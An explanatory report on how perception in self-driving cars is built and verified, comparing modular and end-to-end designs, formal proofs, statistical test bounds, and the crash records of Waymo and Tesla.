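# Engineered and emergent perception in safety-critical AI, and what each allows us to prove

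## Engineered and emergent perception, and the kinds of guarantee

Perception is the step in which a machine turns sensor readings into a picture of its surroundings. A self-driving car, for example, has to get from camera images, radar echoes and the laser distance measurements of lidar to a steering angle and a brake pressure. In engineered perception, people specify the stages or outputs of this step in advance, even if neural networks do the work inside each stage. They might decide that the software will keep a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed, and that later parts of the software will work from that list. In emergent perception, developers train one network to act well, and during training it forms internal representations of the surroundings that nobody specified.

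The difference matters for safety because a proof has to be about stated quantities. If a car's software contains a number that stands for the distance to a pedestrian, an engineer can try to prove what the car will do as that number changes. If the engineer cannot locate such a number, they must prove something else or rely on another kind of evidence. Researchers disagree about how much is lost without the number and how useful it was to begin with. Most of the evidence comes from automated driving.

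### One pedestrian in two systems

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second along a street lined with parked vehicles, and a pedestrian steps off the kerb 25 metres ahead.

In a modular pipeline, engineers split the system into separate perception, prediction, planning and control stages. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical version, which handles the pedestrian roughly as follows. The sensors produce pixels and a small cluster of lidar points. A localisation layer compares the readings with a map to work out where the car is. The perception module then adds an entry to a list, such as "pedestrian, 25 metres ahead, 2 metres to the right, moving left at 1.4 metres per second". The prediction module adds the paths this person might take over the next several seconds, the planning module computes a trajectory that slows the car, and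 the control layer converts the trajectory into a brake command.

The list entry is an example of a designed interface, a point in the system where information must appear as quantities that people defined. The planner can use only the information about the pedestrian that fits into the entry. Object detectors typically pass on only a bounding box and a class label (Kapse, 2026, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*), so the fact that the pedestrian is staring at a phone is lost unless somebody made a field for it. But the interface also lets engineers count missed detections and calculate when they lead to a crash, which they could not do for a system without detections. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker, which links detections from one camera frame to the next, loses the vehicle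 after 9 consecutive misses, and a physics calculation shows that 5 further misses lead to a crash.

An end-to-end system is one that developers train as a whole from sensor input to action, with or without readable intermediate outputs. PilotNet, which Nvidia built in 2016, is about as simple an example as exists. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa et al., 2016) describes a network of nine layers and 250 thousand parameters that takes images from one front camera and outputs a single number, the inverse of the turning radius. Training pushed that number towards the one the human driver had chosen. Between the image and the steering value there are only activations, the arrays of numbers that each layer computes, with no box, label or position. PilotNet only steers, so in the kerb scene the human would have to brake. A network that also controlled speed would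 have a second output, but still only activations between input and output. The team intended the last layers to work as a controller, but noted that end-to-end training makes it impossible to cleanly separate the parts that extract features from the parts that steer.

When the input was an unpaved road, the activations in the early layers traced the road's outline, although nobody had trained the network to find outlines. A larger network may likewise represent the pedestrian in its activations. Researchers look for such representations with a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the brake command depends on it.

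Current systems are harder to classify. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and text and produces text and movements. Camera images and the car's recent motion go into a language model, which writes a short explanation linking a driving decision to its cause. In the kerb scene this might be "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the lane". A second network, the action expert, then refines random noise into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, one pair for each tenth of a second ahead.

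*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes an architecture in which each layer of the action expert can access all of the language model's intermediate results, for the images as well as the sentence, so the written sentence does not seem to be a designed interface. The trajectory can depend on the pedestrian's pixels even when the sentence omits the pedestrian, and nothing in the structure guarantees a reaction when the sentence includes one. Nvidia's developers used further training to bring reasoning and action into line, which would have been unnecessary if the architecture enforced agreement, and measured a 37% improvement in consistency.

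### The range between them

Real systems fall at many points between the classical pipeline and PilotNet. At the engineered end, people write the procedure by hand, as in older lane detectors that fit curves to edges in the image. These detectors can mistake a guardrail or a crack in the asphalt for a lane marking, and *DeepDriving* (Chen, Seff and colleagues, 2015) cites this weakness as a reason for its design.

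That design is a learned module with specified outputs. Chen and colleagues chose 13 numbers that a highway driver would need: the car's angle to the road, and distances to lane markings and to the cars in front. They trained a network to estimate these from 484,815 labelled screenshots of a racing game. A short hand-written program then computed a steering command proportional to the angle minus the ratio of the car's offset from the lane centre to the road width. Anyone can read that formula, but not the network that supplies its inputs. None of the 13 numbers refers to a pedestrian, so the system could not represent someone stepping off the kerb as a person, however good the network.

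Most modern modular pipelines resemble *DeepDriving* with a longer list of outputs. Their interfaces are engineered, but the contents are learned, so the contrast between engineered and emergent perception is one of degree. Saying that a car has "engineered perception" usually means that people chose what its networks report, and rarely that they know how the networks arrive at it. The same holds for a neurosymbolic system, in which a network recognises concepts and explicit rules are applied to them. Such a system can learn a reasoning shortcut, which is a wrong assignment of meanings to concepts that still gives right answers on the training data. If the rule is "stop for a pedestrian or a red light", a network that confuses the two concepts will stop correctly until someone adds a rule that treats them differently.

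Some jointly trained systems still expose objects and lanes. The best-known is UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. Its parts track other road users, map the road, forecast motion, predict which cells of a ground grid will be occupied, and plan. An engineer can read off a pedestrian's track. However, the parts pass each other learned vectors instead of boxes, and the planner also draws directly on the shared image features, so the track may not contain everything that shapes the plan. The last step is a partial exception, because an optimiser uses a formula written by people to push the path away from cells forecast to be occupied. The formula weighs collision risk against closeness to the original plan, so it penalises a path through those cells but does not forbid it, which limits its use in a proof.

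Developers accept this loss of clarity because jointly trained systems tend to drive better. *UniTeD* (2026), a system of the same family, scored 2.8 points higher on planning when its developers trained perception and planning together instead of separately. Not all the evidence supports joint training. When Chen and colleagues trained a network to map game images straight to steering, it followed empty tracks easily but often hit other cars in traffic. That network learned from about 80,000 images, so the result is weak evidence about systems that learn from the data of whole fleets.

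The field's terminology obscures some of this. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls both *DeepDriving* and UniAD end-to-end because their learned structure serves the final plan. If "end-to-end" means that the system is trained as a whole, from sensor to action, *DeepDriving* does not qualify, because its controller is not trained. It is more informative to ask which parts people engineered: the algorithm, the vocabulary of outputs, or the training target.

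| System | Algorithm | Vocabulary | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older lane detectors | Hand-written | Lane curves | None |
| *DeepDriving*, by Chen and colleagues | Learned network, hand-written controller | 13 angles and distances | True values of the 13 quantities |
| UniAD, by Hu and colleagues | Learned, except for the final collision step | Tracks, maps and occupied cells, with learned vectors between stages | Labels for each task, plus recorded driving |
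| PilotNet, by Bojarski and colleagues | Learned | Steering value only | Human steering |
| *Alpamayo-R1* | Learned | Written explanation, acceleration, curvature | Labelled explanations and recorded driving, then rewards |

For proofs, the vocabulary matters most, because requirements have to be stated in its terms. The training target determines what a number means. A number trained against true distances is an estimate of distance, whether or not it is accurate, while a number inside PilotNet represents whatever happened to help with steering. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a small road-following network whose internal units came to represent different things depending on the training data. When Pomerleau trained it on roads of one fixed width, the units became filters for whole roads. When he trained the same architecture, with the same outputs, on roads of varying width, a typical unit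 responded only to the left edge. Pomerleau counted this as an advantage, since "the data, not the programmer" determined the important features, but it is also the main difficulty in proving things about those features.

In 1989 ALVINN drove a converted van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood. Modular pipelines then dominated the industry for more than two decades. In 2016 PilotNet, trained on 72 hours of recorded driving, steered for about 98% of a typical trip in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. The planning-oriented networks began with UniAD in 2023, and in 2024 Tesla replaced its hand-written driving code with a single network, as Nebot and Berrio Perez recount. Large driving models followed, which learn from very large collections of driving data much as language models learn from text. *Alpamayo-R1* in 2025 had versions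 of up to 7 billion parameters. In June 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced its successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, which it describes as a model of 34 billion parameters with up to seven cameras. ALVINN had about 37,000 connections, so anyone verifying a whole driving network now faces one nearly a million times larger.

### What a proof needs

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to any formal verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The property, or specification, states precisely what the system must or must not do, in terms a proof can use. A verification program takes all three inputs and determines whether the property holds, usually giving a counterexample if it does not. In the kerb scene, the system model covers the software, the network's weights and the physics of the brakes. The environment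 model covers how fast people walk, how well the tyres grip and how a street turns into an image. The property is that the car does not hit the pedestrian.

The environment model deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. If it assumes that pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second, the proof does not cover a runner. Developers already specify an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to work, but a description such as "urban streets in daylight" still has to be translated into mathematics. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the relevant variables of rush-hour traffic. Making the assumptions broader does not help much, because a model in which pedestrians may do anything produces many spurious failures. Seshia and colleagues suggest choosing assumptions that the car can monitor as it drives,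 so that it can at least detect when the proof no longer applies.

### Why pixels resist specification

"Never hit a pedestrian" is easy to write as a statement about the world. Let C(t) be the space the car occupies at time t and P(t) the space the pedestrian occupies. Then C(t) and P(t) must never overlap. But the network receives an array of pixel values, not P(t).

Tools that verify neural networks normally take a specification that pairs a condition selecting a region of inputs with a condition the outputs must then satisfy (*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, 2026). If a car must brake when a pedestrian steps into the road, the output condition is simply that the car brakes. The input condition would have to be a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when the image shows a pedestrian stepping into the road. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues,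 2019) explains that nobody can write this formula, because it would have to cover every such image, in any weather and from any camera angle, and no exact account exists of what a pedestrian looks like. Such a formula would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, which would make the network redundant. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) makes the same argument about stop signs, which vary much less than pedestrians.

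Defining a pedestrian in words is not much easier than defining one in pixels. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which, read literally, excludes someone in a wheelchair. It concludes that the dataset must count as part of the specification. In practice, then, the people who label the images decide what counts as a pedestrian.

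These problems don't arise when the inputs already have a meaning. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, takes in quantities such as the position of an intruding aircraft. Researchers have proved properties of a neural version by expressing them as inequalities over those quantities. Girard-Satabin and colleagues note that this setting bypasses perception altogether.

Researchers have worked around the missing formula by using simulators or additional networks, but the proofs then depend on how well those components represent the real world. Girard-Satabin and colleagues include a simulator in the proof. It turns settings, including the number and positions of pedestrians, into images, and the proof covers every setting. "Pedestrian" then means what the simulator draws. Xie and colleagues include a second network in the specification, which requires the driving network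 to slow down whenever the second network detects a stop sign. If the second network misses a sign, the requirement doesn't apply to that image. They therefore advise training the two networks on different data to reduce the risk of a common-cause failure, in which one condition makes supposedly independent components fail together. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a learned model that turns the vehicle's state into an image, so its proofs hold for real driving only as far as that model resembles a real camera.

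Seshia and colleagues would specify the whole vehicle rather than the perception component, for instance by requiring the vehicle to keep a minimum distance from any object while it moves. This is the right requirement, but proving it still means reasoning about every step from the street to the brakes, including the camera.

A designed interface partly helps here. Once a detector outputs boxes, engineers can define good detection in one line. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) calls pedestrian detection safe if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled one. A computer can check that on any labelled image. But there are no labels on the road, and *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) lists the absence of ground truth among the basic obstacles to monitoring. The interface therefore reduces the pixel problem but doesn't remove it.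 Engineers still have to show that the reported position lies within some margin of the true position, but they can reason about everything downstream using the reported position. An emergent system has no reported position, so they cannot make such a claim about it.

### Four grades of guarantee

People use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different kinds. Four of them recur in the evidence on perception.

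The first kind of guarantee is a proof that holds for every input in a set. The usual example is local robustness. Given one image on which the network correctly brakes for the pedestrian, the proof shows that it also brakes on every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most a small amount ε. Many such proofs compute a certified bound, a limit that the network's output cannot exceed for any input in the set; "certified" here is unrelated to a regulator's certificate. The proof covers far more images than any test could, including ones that no camera has recorded, but they are all near-copies of a single photograph. An image of the same pedestrian half a metre to the left will generally fall outside the set. This kind of guarantee is available for both engineered and emergent perception, because stating it requires only pixels and an output.

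A proof can be conditional on a perception contract, which limits how far perceived quantities may differ from true ones. The limit is chosen so that the rest of the system is provably safe within it. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second. It travels 5 metres during the delay and 10 while braking. If the reported distance to a pedestrian standing in its lane is never wrong by more than 1 metre, a car that starts to brake when the report falls to 16 metres will stop in time. This guarantee fails if the detector misses the pedestrian altogether. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, therefore also ask for a detection range, limits on uncertainty and limits on timing, each for particular driving scenarios.

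Engineers can build the same reasoning into a runtime validation layer, a separate component that checks each proposed action before the vehicle carries it out. When the plans come from an end-to-end network, the layer can reject any that would not stop the car within the reported distance. But the layer needs a source for that distance, and if it uses the network's camera, low sun can disable both the layer and the network at once.

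A statistical bound comes from testing. If a car meets 3,000 pedestrians in independent trials and handles all of them correctly, its developers can state with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such encounters. The 95% means that a car with a higher failure rate would pass the same test less than 5% of the time. The calculation is the same whatever the car's architecture. The main risk is relying on the bound on streets unlike those in the trials, where it doesn't apply.

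The broadest grade is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. People still have to judge what counts as acceptable. Standards for road vehicles, including ISO's, rely on such arguments, and the calculation with 9 and 5 missed detections belongs to one. A safety case can draw on all the other grades. For systems built on very large networks, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends proving properties of the parts that have explicit specifications and using those proofs to support an argument about the whole system.

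The grades are not ranked, since a proof about near-copies of one photograph may be less useful to a regulator than a modest statistical bound from real streets. They also depend on one another. The braking proof needs an estimate of how often the 1-metre limit holds, which can only come from testing. If trials support a figure of 99.9% of encounters, at 95% confidence, then the claim that the car will stop for the pedestrian is statistical, even though it relies on a proof.

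## Statistical guarantees and the data they need

If a system handles 3,000 independent encounters with pedestrians without a failure, testers can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. A system that fails with probability p on each independent trial passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Ruling out a failure rate of p at 95% confidence requires this probability to fall to 5%, so np has to reach the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. Testers therefore need about 3/p trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7/p trials in total, and if two occur, about 6.3/p. The rule suits emergent perception well because it does not depend on a system's architecture, but it requires many trials when p is small.

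*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applied the rule to road deaths. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate.

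In 2016, RAND's figure of 275 million miles seemed too large for any company to reach in testing before selling a product. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. It was adding more than 4 million a week, so it probably passed RAND's figure in July. To satisfy the rule, the miles must also be free of deaths and come from one unchanged system, on roads like those behind the fatality rate for human drivers.

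### Splitting one failure into several

If testing a whole car takes 3/p samples, engineers might hope that testing its parts takes fewer. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) proves a theorem to this effect. "Semantic abstraction" is the paper's name for a modular design whose parts have clear meanings. Both researchers worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems and later proposed the RSS rules for safe distances.

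Their argument begins with the end-to-end system. Let ε be the highest acceptable failure rate. Distinguishing a system that fails at rate ε from one that fails at 2ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples, because with far fewer, neither system is likely to fail even once. Validation alone requires that many, and they expect training to need several orders of magnitude more.

A modular system gives the tester more to count. Suppose that the car hits another vehicle only if T things go wrong together: the camera detector misses the vehicle, the radar detector misses it too, and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. Call these events z₁ to z_T. If they were fully independent, the probability of the collision would be the product of their separate probabilities. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua ask for something weaker. An event is c-approximately independent of the others if their occurrence multiplies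 its probability by at most c. With c = 1.1, a failure of the camera makes a failure of the radar at most 10% more likely. The joint failure g then obeys

P(g) ≤ c^T × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T).

Testing can bound the failure probability of each part separately. If a part never fails in m random examples, a standard inequality shows that its failure probability is at most 4 ln(1/δ)/m, where δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. For the bounds on all T parts to hold at once, T/δ replaces 1/δ.

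Suppose camera, lidar and radar channels all run on the same ten million examples and none of them fails. With δ = 5%, each channel's failure probability is at most 4 × ln(60)/10⁷, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying this bound by c = 1.1 and cubing the result gives a bound of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ on the joint failure probability. Testing the same claim directly would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ examples under the 3/p rule.

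Ten million examples establish only that each of the three component events has a probability below about two in a million. If the events are assumed to be independent, their probabilities multiply, which puts the probability of all three occurring together below one in a hundred million billion. With m examples, each bound shrinks in proportion to 1/m, so their product shrinks in proportion to 1/m³. An end-to-end network has no component events to count, only successes and failures of the whole, so its bound can shrink no faster than 1/m. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore call this reduction in the data needed "impossible for an end-to-end system".

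So far the bound covers one kind of accident. For a whole car with k sub-modules that each prevent one kind, the paper proves a lemma that the failure probability is at most twice the sum of the sub-modules' failure probabilities, plus the probability that the car fails although every sub-module worked. The lemma requires that all the sub-modules work at the same time at least half the time, which any usable car would satisfy. The paper compares the remaining failures to a sudden tyre explosion and assumes that their probability is close to zero.

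That assumption is hard to accept for perception, because the leftover term includes every danger for which nobody built a module. *DeepDriving* uses 13 numbers to describe lanes and other cars, so its leftover term would include every collision with a pedestrian and every case in which the planner misuses a correct detection. Without further assumptions, the only way to measure the leftover term is to run the whole system and wait for failures, which again takes 3/p trials. If the term's true value is one in a billion, the car fails about that often, even if the modules' failure probability is bounded by 10⁻¹⁸.

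The contrast with end-to-end systems is also less sharp than the theorem suggests. The product bound requires separate failures that a tester can count, but the parts' outputs need not have human meanings. Two end-to-end networks, one using only cameras and the other only lidar, would qualify if either could apply the brakes, although the car would brake needlessly more often. A designed interface makes failures easier to count. A tester can check in every labelled scene whether a detector reported a vehicle, even a parked one that threatens nobody, but checking whether an end-to-end network braked is informative only in the rare scenes that call for braking.

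Applying results from parked cars to dangerous ones also requires assuming that the detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than a vehicle in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that dangerous vehicles are close and so easier to see, and that rare types of vehicle are more likely to be at the side of the road than straight ahead. This is plausible for ordinary traffic, but it may not hold for a lorry lying on its side across the lane, because its position makes it both dangerous and unfamiliar.

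### When the parts fail together

Suppose that a shared condition, perhaps slush thrown over the whole sensor housing, blinds all three channels in one example out of ten million. The true rate of joint failure is then at least 10⁻⁷, more than ten billion times the calculated bound. A test of ten million examples has a probability of e⁻¹, or 37%, of containing no instance of the condition. In that case the engineers see no sign of the problem and calculate 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ as before. Their arithmetic is correct, but they used 1.1 for c when the right value was about ten million.

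More testing can rule out a shared failure condition, but it takes as many examples as would be needed without the theorem. Ruling out a condition with a frequency of 10⁻⁷ takes 3 × 10⁷ failure-free examples, and ruling out one at 10⁻¹⁷ takes 3 × 10¹⁷. Measuring c directly takes no less data, because it requires counting joint failures, and two independent channels that each fail once in a million examples fail together once in a trillion. The theorem therefore reduces the test data needed only when engineers have some other reason to believe the channels are independent.

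Software engineers once hoped that programs developed separately would fail independently. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a missile-defence decision problem. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and students working separately made mistakes in the same places.

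The same effect can arise between sensors that share no hardware or code. Suppose that the weather is bad 1% of the time, that each sensor misses 1 object in 100 in bad weather and 1 in 100,000 otherwise, and that the misses are independent within each kind of weather. Each sensor's average miss rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, so multiplying the averages for two sensors suggests that both miss the same object about 1.2 times in 100 million. The true figure is about 1 in a million, 83 times higher. For three sensors, the true figure is about 7,500 times higher than the product of the averages. The products are too low because nearly all the joint misses happen in bad weather, when every sensor's miss rate is far above its average.

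Using sensors that rely on different physics is a sensible response, since conditions that are bad for one may be harmless to another. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* argues for combining cameras, lidar and radar on this basis. Lidar measures shape, cameras read signs and colours, and radar works through heavy rain, fog or dust that obscures a camera's view. The post doesn't report how often all three miss the same object, which is the rate needed for the product bound. It also describes a move from many specialised modules to fewer, larger models. If one model fuses the data from all three sensors, a fault in that model can affect all three, even though they rely on different physics.

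A developer could measure dependence between pairs of sensors by running a separate detector for each sensor on the same recorded drives. If each misses 1 object in 1,000, a few million labelled objects would show whether pairs fail together more often than once in a million. Triple misses are much harder to study. They are rarer, and when all three sensors miss an object, the log contains nothing to label unless the car hits the object or a person watching the video notices it.

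A smaller problem is that the bounds assume random, independent examples. Ten million camera frames at ten frames per second cover only 278 hours of driving, and most frames nearly duplicate the one before. The number of independent encounters may be thousands of times smaller than the number of frames.

### What Waymo's miles establish

Fleet data avoid the independence problem because they count failures of the whole car, but somebody must drive the miles. On 28 September, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reported Waymo's newest figures, which cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

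Waymo gets its own crash data from the reports that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires from every operator of automated vehicles. It takes the figures for human drivers from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For both, it counts crashed vehicles per mile, regardless of fault. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to compensate.

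The counts below are calculated from Waymo's percentages and totals. The confidence intervals here are approximations that treat the human rate as exactly known. Waymo's own intervals appear in its charts.

| Outcome | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% fewer |
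| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer | 85% to 97% fewer |
| Head-on crash with airbag | 13 | 9 | Not significant | 68% fewer to 31% more |

The results in the first four rows are about as certain as statistics of this kind can be, at least as comparisons with the average driver on these streets. The intervals are still too narrow, because they account only for random variation in the number of crashes. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, outside the table's interval. The choice of benchmark adds more uncertainty here than the limited number of miles.

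*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. It used the operators' crash reports to judge whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash, rather than adjusting the human figures upwards. Of 736 crashes, 78% did not meet this test. Waymo had 64 crashes that met it or might have, in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. That is a rate of 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, which gives a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

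The two methods use very different human crash rates. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, partly because their area includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, and partly because they don't adjust for unreported crashes. Yet both methods give large estimated reductions for the city, 90% and 76% respectively. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models. Three methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by a factor of three or more.

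Questions about individual cities and types of crash remain open. Teoh and colleagues found slightly more crashes than for human drivers in Austin, but that figure is based on only two crashes. They had three crashes involving cyclists, and the interval ranged from 62% fewer than for human drivers to more than three times as many.

It is also unclear whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. According to *Rise of the machines*, human drivers on comparable streets were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is higher than RAND's 1.09 because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, and only on city streets. Waymo had no fatal crashes in its first 50 million miles, but a fleet of average human drivers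 would also have had none about a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, such a fleet would expect six, and Waymo could claim a significantly lower rate only if it had been involved in at most one. It has had about three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most about three were fatal, leaving aside any cases that still await a police report.

### Tesla's larger and less comparable record

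Tesla has data from far more miles but can show less with it. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while a human driver watches and takes over when necessary. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, the company reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million. With that many collisions, chance alone would shift the rate by only about 7%. Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, notes that Tesla compares this with one collision per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, a rate eight times as high.

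Most of the criticism concerns the second number. Senator Markey's office (2026) pointed out in a letter to NHTSA that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but took the national figure from crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, which include many milder ones. When Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan used airbag crashes for both figures, the advertised factor of ten fell to about three, Electrek reported. Even a factor of three overstates the software's benefit, since the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American car 12.8. In the Reuters investigation behind these findings, ten of eleven traffic-safety researchers called the statistics misleading marketing (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla concedes that differences in reporting and fleet age may skew the comparison, but calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

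The number of crashes attributed to FSD also depends on the time window used. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the software was active within five seconds of impact, so if a driver sees trouble coming, takes over, and crashes six seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* lists the five-second rule among the threats to the validity of Tesla's figures.

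Comparing Teslas with other Teslas is fairer because it removes the differences in age and equipment. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which supports its requests for regulatory exemptions, reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the class of road. But drivers still choose when to switch FSD on, and they still supervise it. If FSD misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes in time, there is no collision to record. The figures therefore measure the combined performance of the driver and the network, and they would look much the same if the network missed pedestrians quite often and drivers nearly always caught the mistake.

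Tesla's driverless taxis would be a better comparison for Waymo's, but there is too little data for a firm conclusion. Electrek counted 14 reported crashes in roughly 800,000 miles in Austin up to February 2026 and put the rate at about four times the human average. That comparison depends heavily on how many of the 14 a person would have reported. If the share were 22%, as Teoh and colleagues found for earlier driverless cars, the rate would be about 3.9 crashes per million miles, close to their human figure of 3.5 for Austin. The true share is probably higher, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial incidents in June 2025.

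Raw crash counts add little because a count without matching mileage does not give a rate. For example, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla's record month* that there were 236 driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. Most operators publish no mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the share of crashes of each type, which does not require mileage. These shares can show what a fleet is relatively bad at, but not how often it crashes, because doubling the number of crashes of every type would leave them unchanged.

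Fleet statistics measure the combined effect of perception and everything else that affects crashes, so comparing the two companies does not test engineered against emergent perception. Waymo uses lidar, radar, detailed maps, remote human assistance and a runtime validation layer. Its cars also keep to the speed limit and are never driven drunk, which would reduce crashes even with mediocre perception. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, which could be due to good detection, long following distances, or both. Waymo is also not a clean example of engineered perception, because it has moved to a few large networks.

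### Evidence after a software update

Every rate so far is an average over past miles, and the software that drove them may no longer be on the road. Waymo pools all its driverless miles across software and hardware releases because, it argues, splitting them would reduce statistical power and recent miles dominate the total anyway. Recent miles do make up a large share, with more than a third of the 271 million driven in the first half of 2026.

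Comparing successive data releases gives a rough estimate for the newest months. Waymo (2026) reported in June that, over 220 million miles through the end of March, it had 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. Subtracting those figures from the ones in the later release leaves roughly 30 injury crashes between April and June, against about 160 expected. The reduction therefore stayed about the same while the company was expanding its service areas.

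The time a fleet would need to test a new release's safety depends on the type of crash being measured. If the whole fleet ran the new software, it would drive 4 million miles a week. Average human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes over that distance, so a release that drove no better than they do would be noticeable within days. For crashes with serious injury or death, the 3/p rule requires about 14 million miles without such a crash, which would take three and a half weeks. For fatal crashes, it requires 136 million miles, which would take about eight months.

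Those times apply to a release that has become as bad as the average human. A subtler decline takes much longer to detect. Waymo has had about one crash with serious injury or death per 90 million miles, or one every five months at its current pace. If an update doubled that rate, it could take years to detect the change from these crashes alone, and Waymo would have released many more updates by then.

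The mix of roads that FSD drives on changes, as well as its software. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a highly critical account by a pseudonymous analyst, reports that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. City streets produce more collisions per mile, so the overall rate can worsen even if the software has not changed, or stay level while the software improves.

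Conservative Bayesian inference is a partial answer. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set it out in 2011, and Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues later applied it to autonomous vehicles. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires an assessor to state how likely every possible failure rate is, which no assessor can honestly do. The conservative version requires only one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend, and then uses the least favourable probability distribution over failure rates that fits them.

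Suppose that, before any driving, an assessor is 90% sure that a car's fatal failure rate is no higher than a goal set at one tenth of RAND's human rate. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the car's rate is exactly the goal and a 10% chance that it is just above the human rate, since that is the worse-than-human rate that takes the most miles without a death to rule out. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is better than human are 9 × e^(n(p − ε)), where p is the human rate and ε is the goal. These odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after 76 million miles, compared with 275 million under the 3/p rule. The reduction depends entirely on the initial belief, and an assessor who starts at 50% needs 300 million miles.

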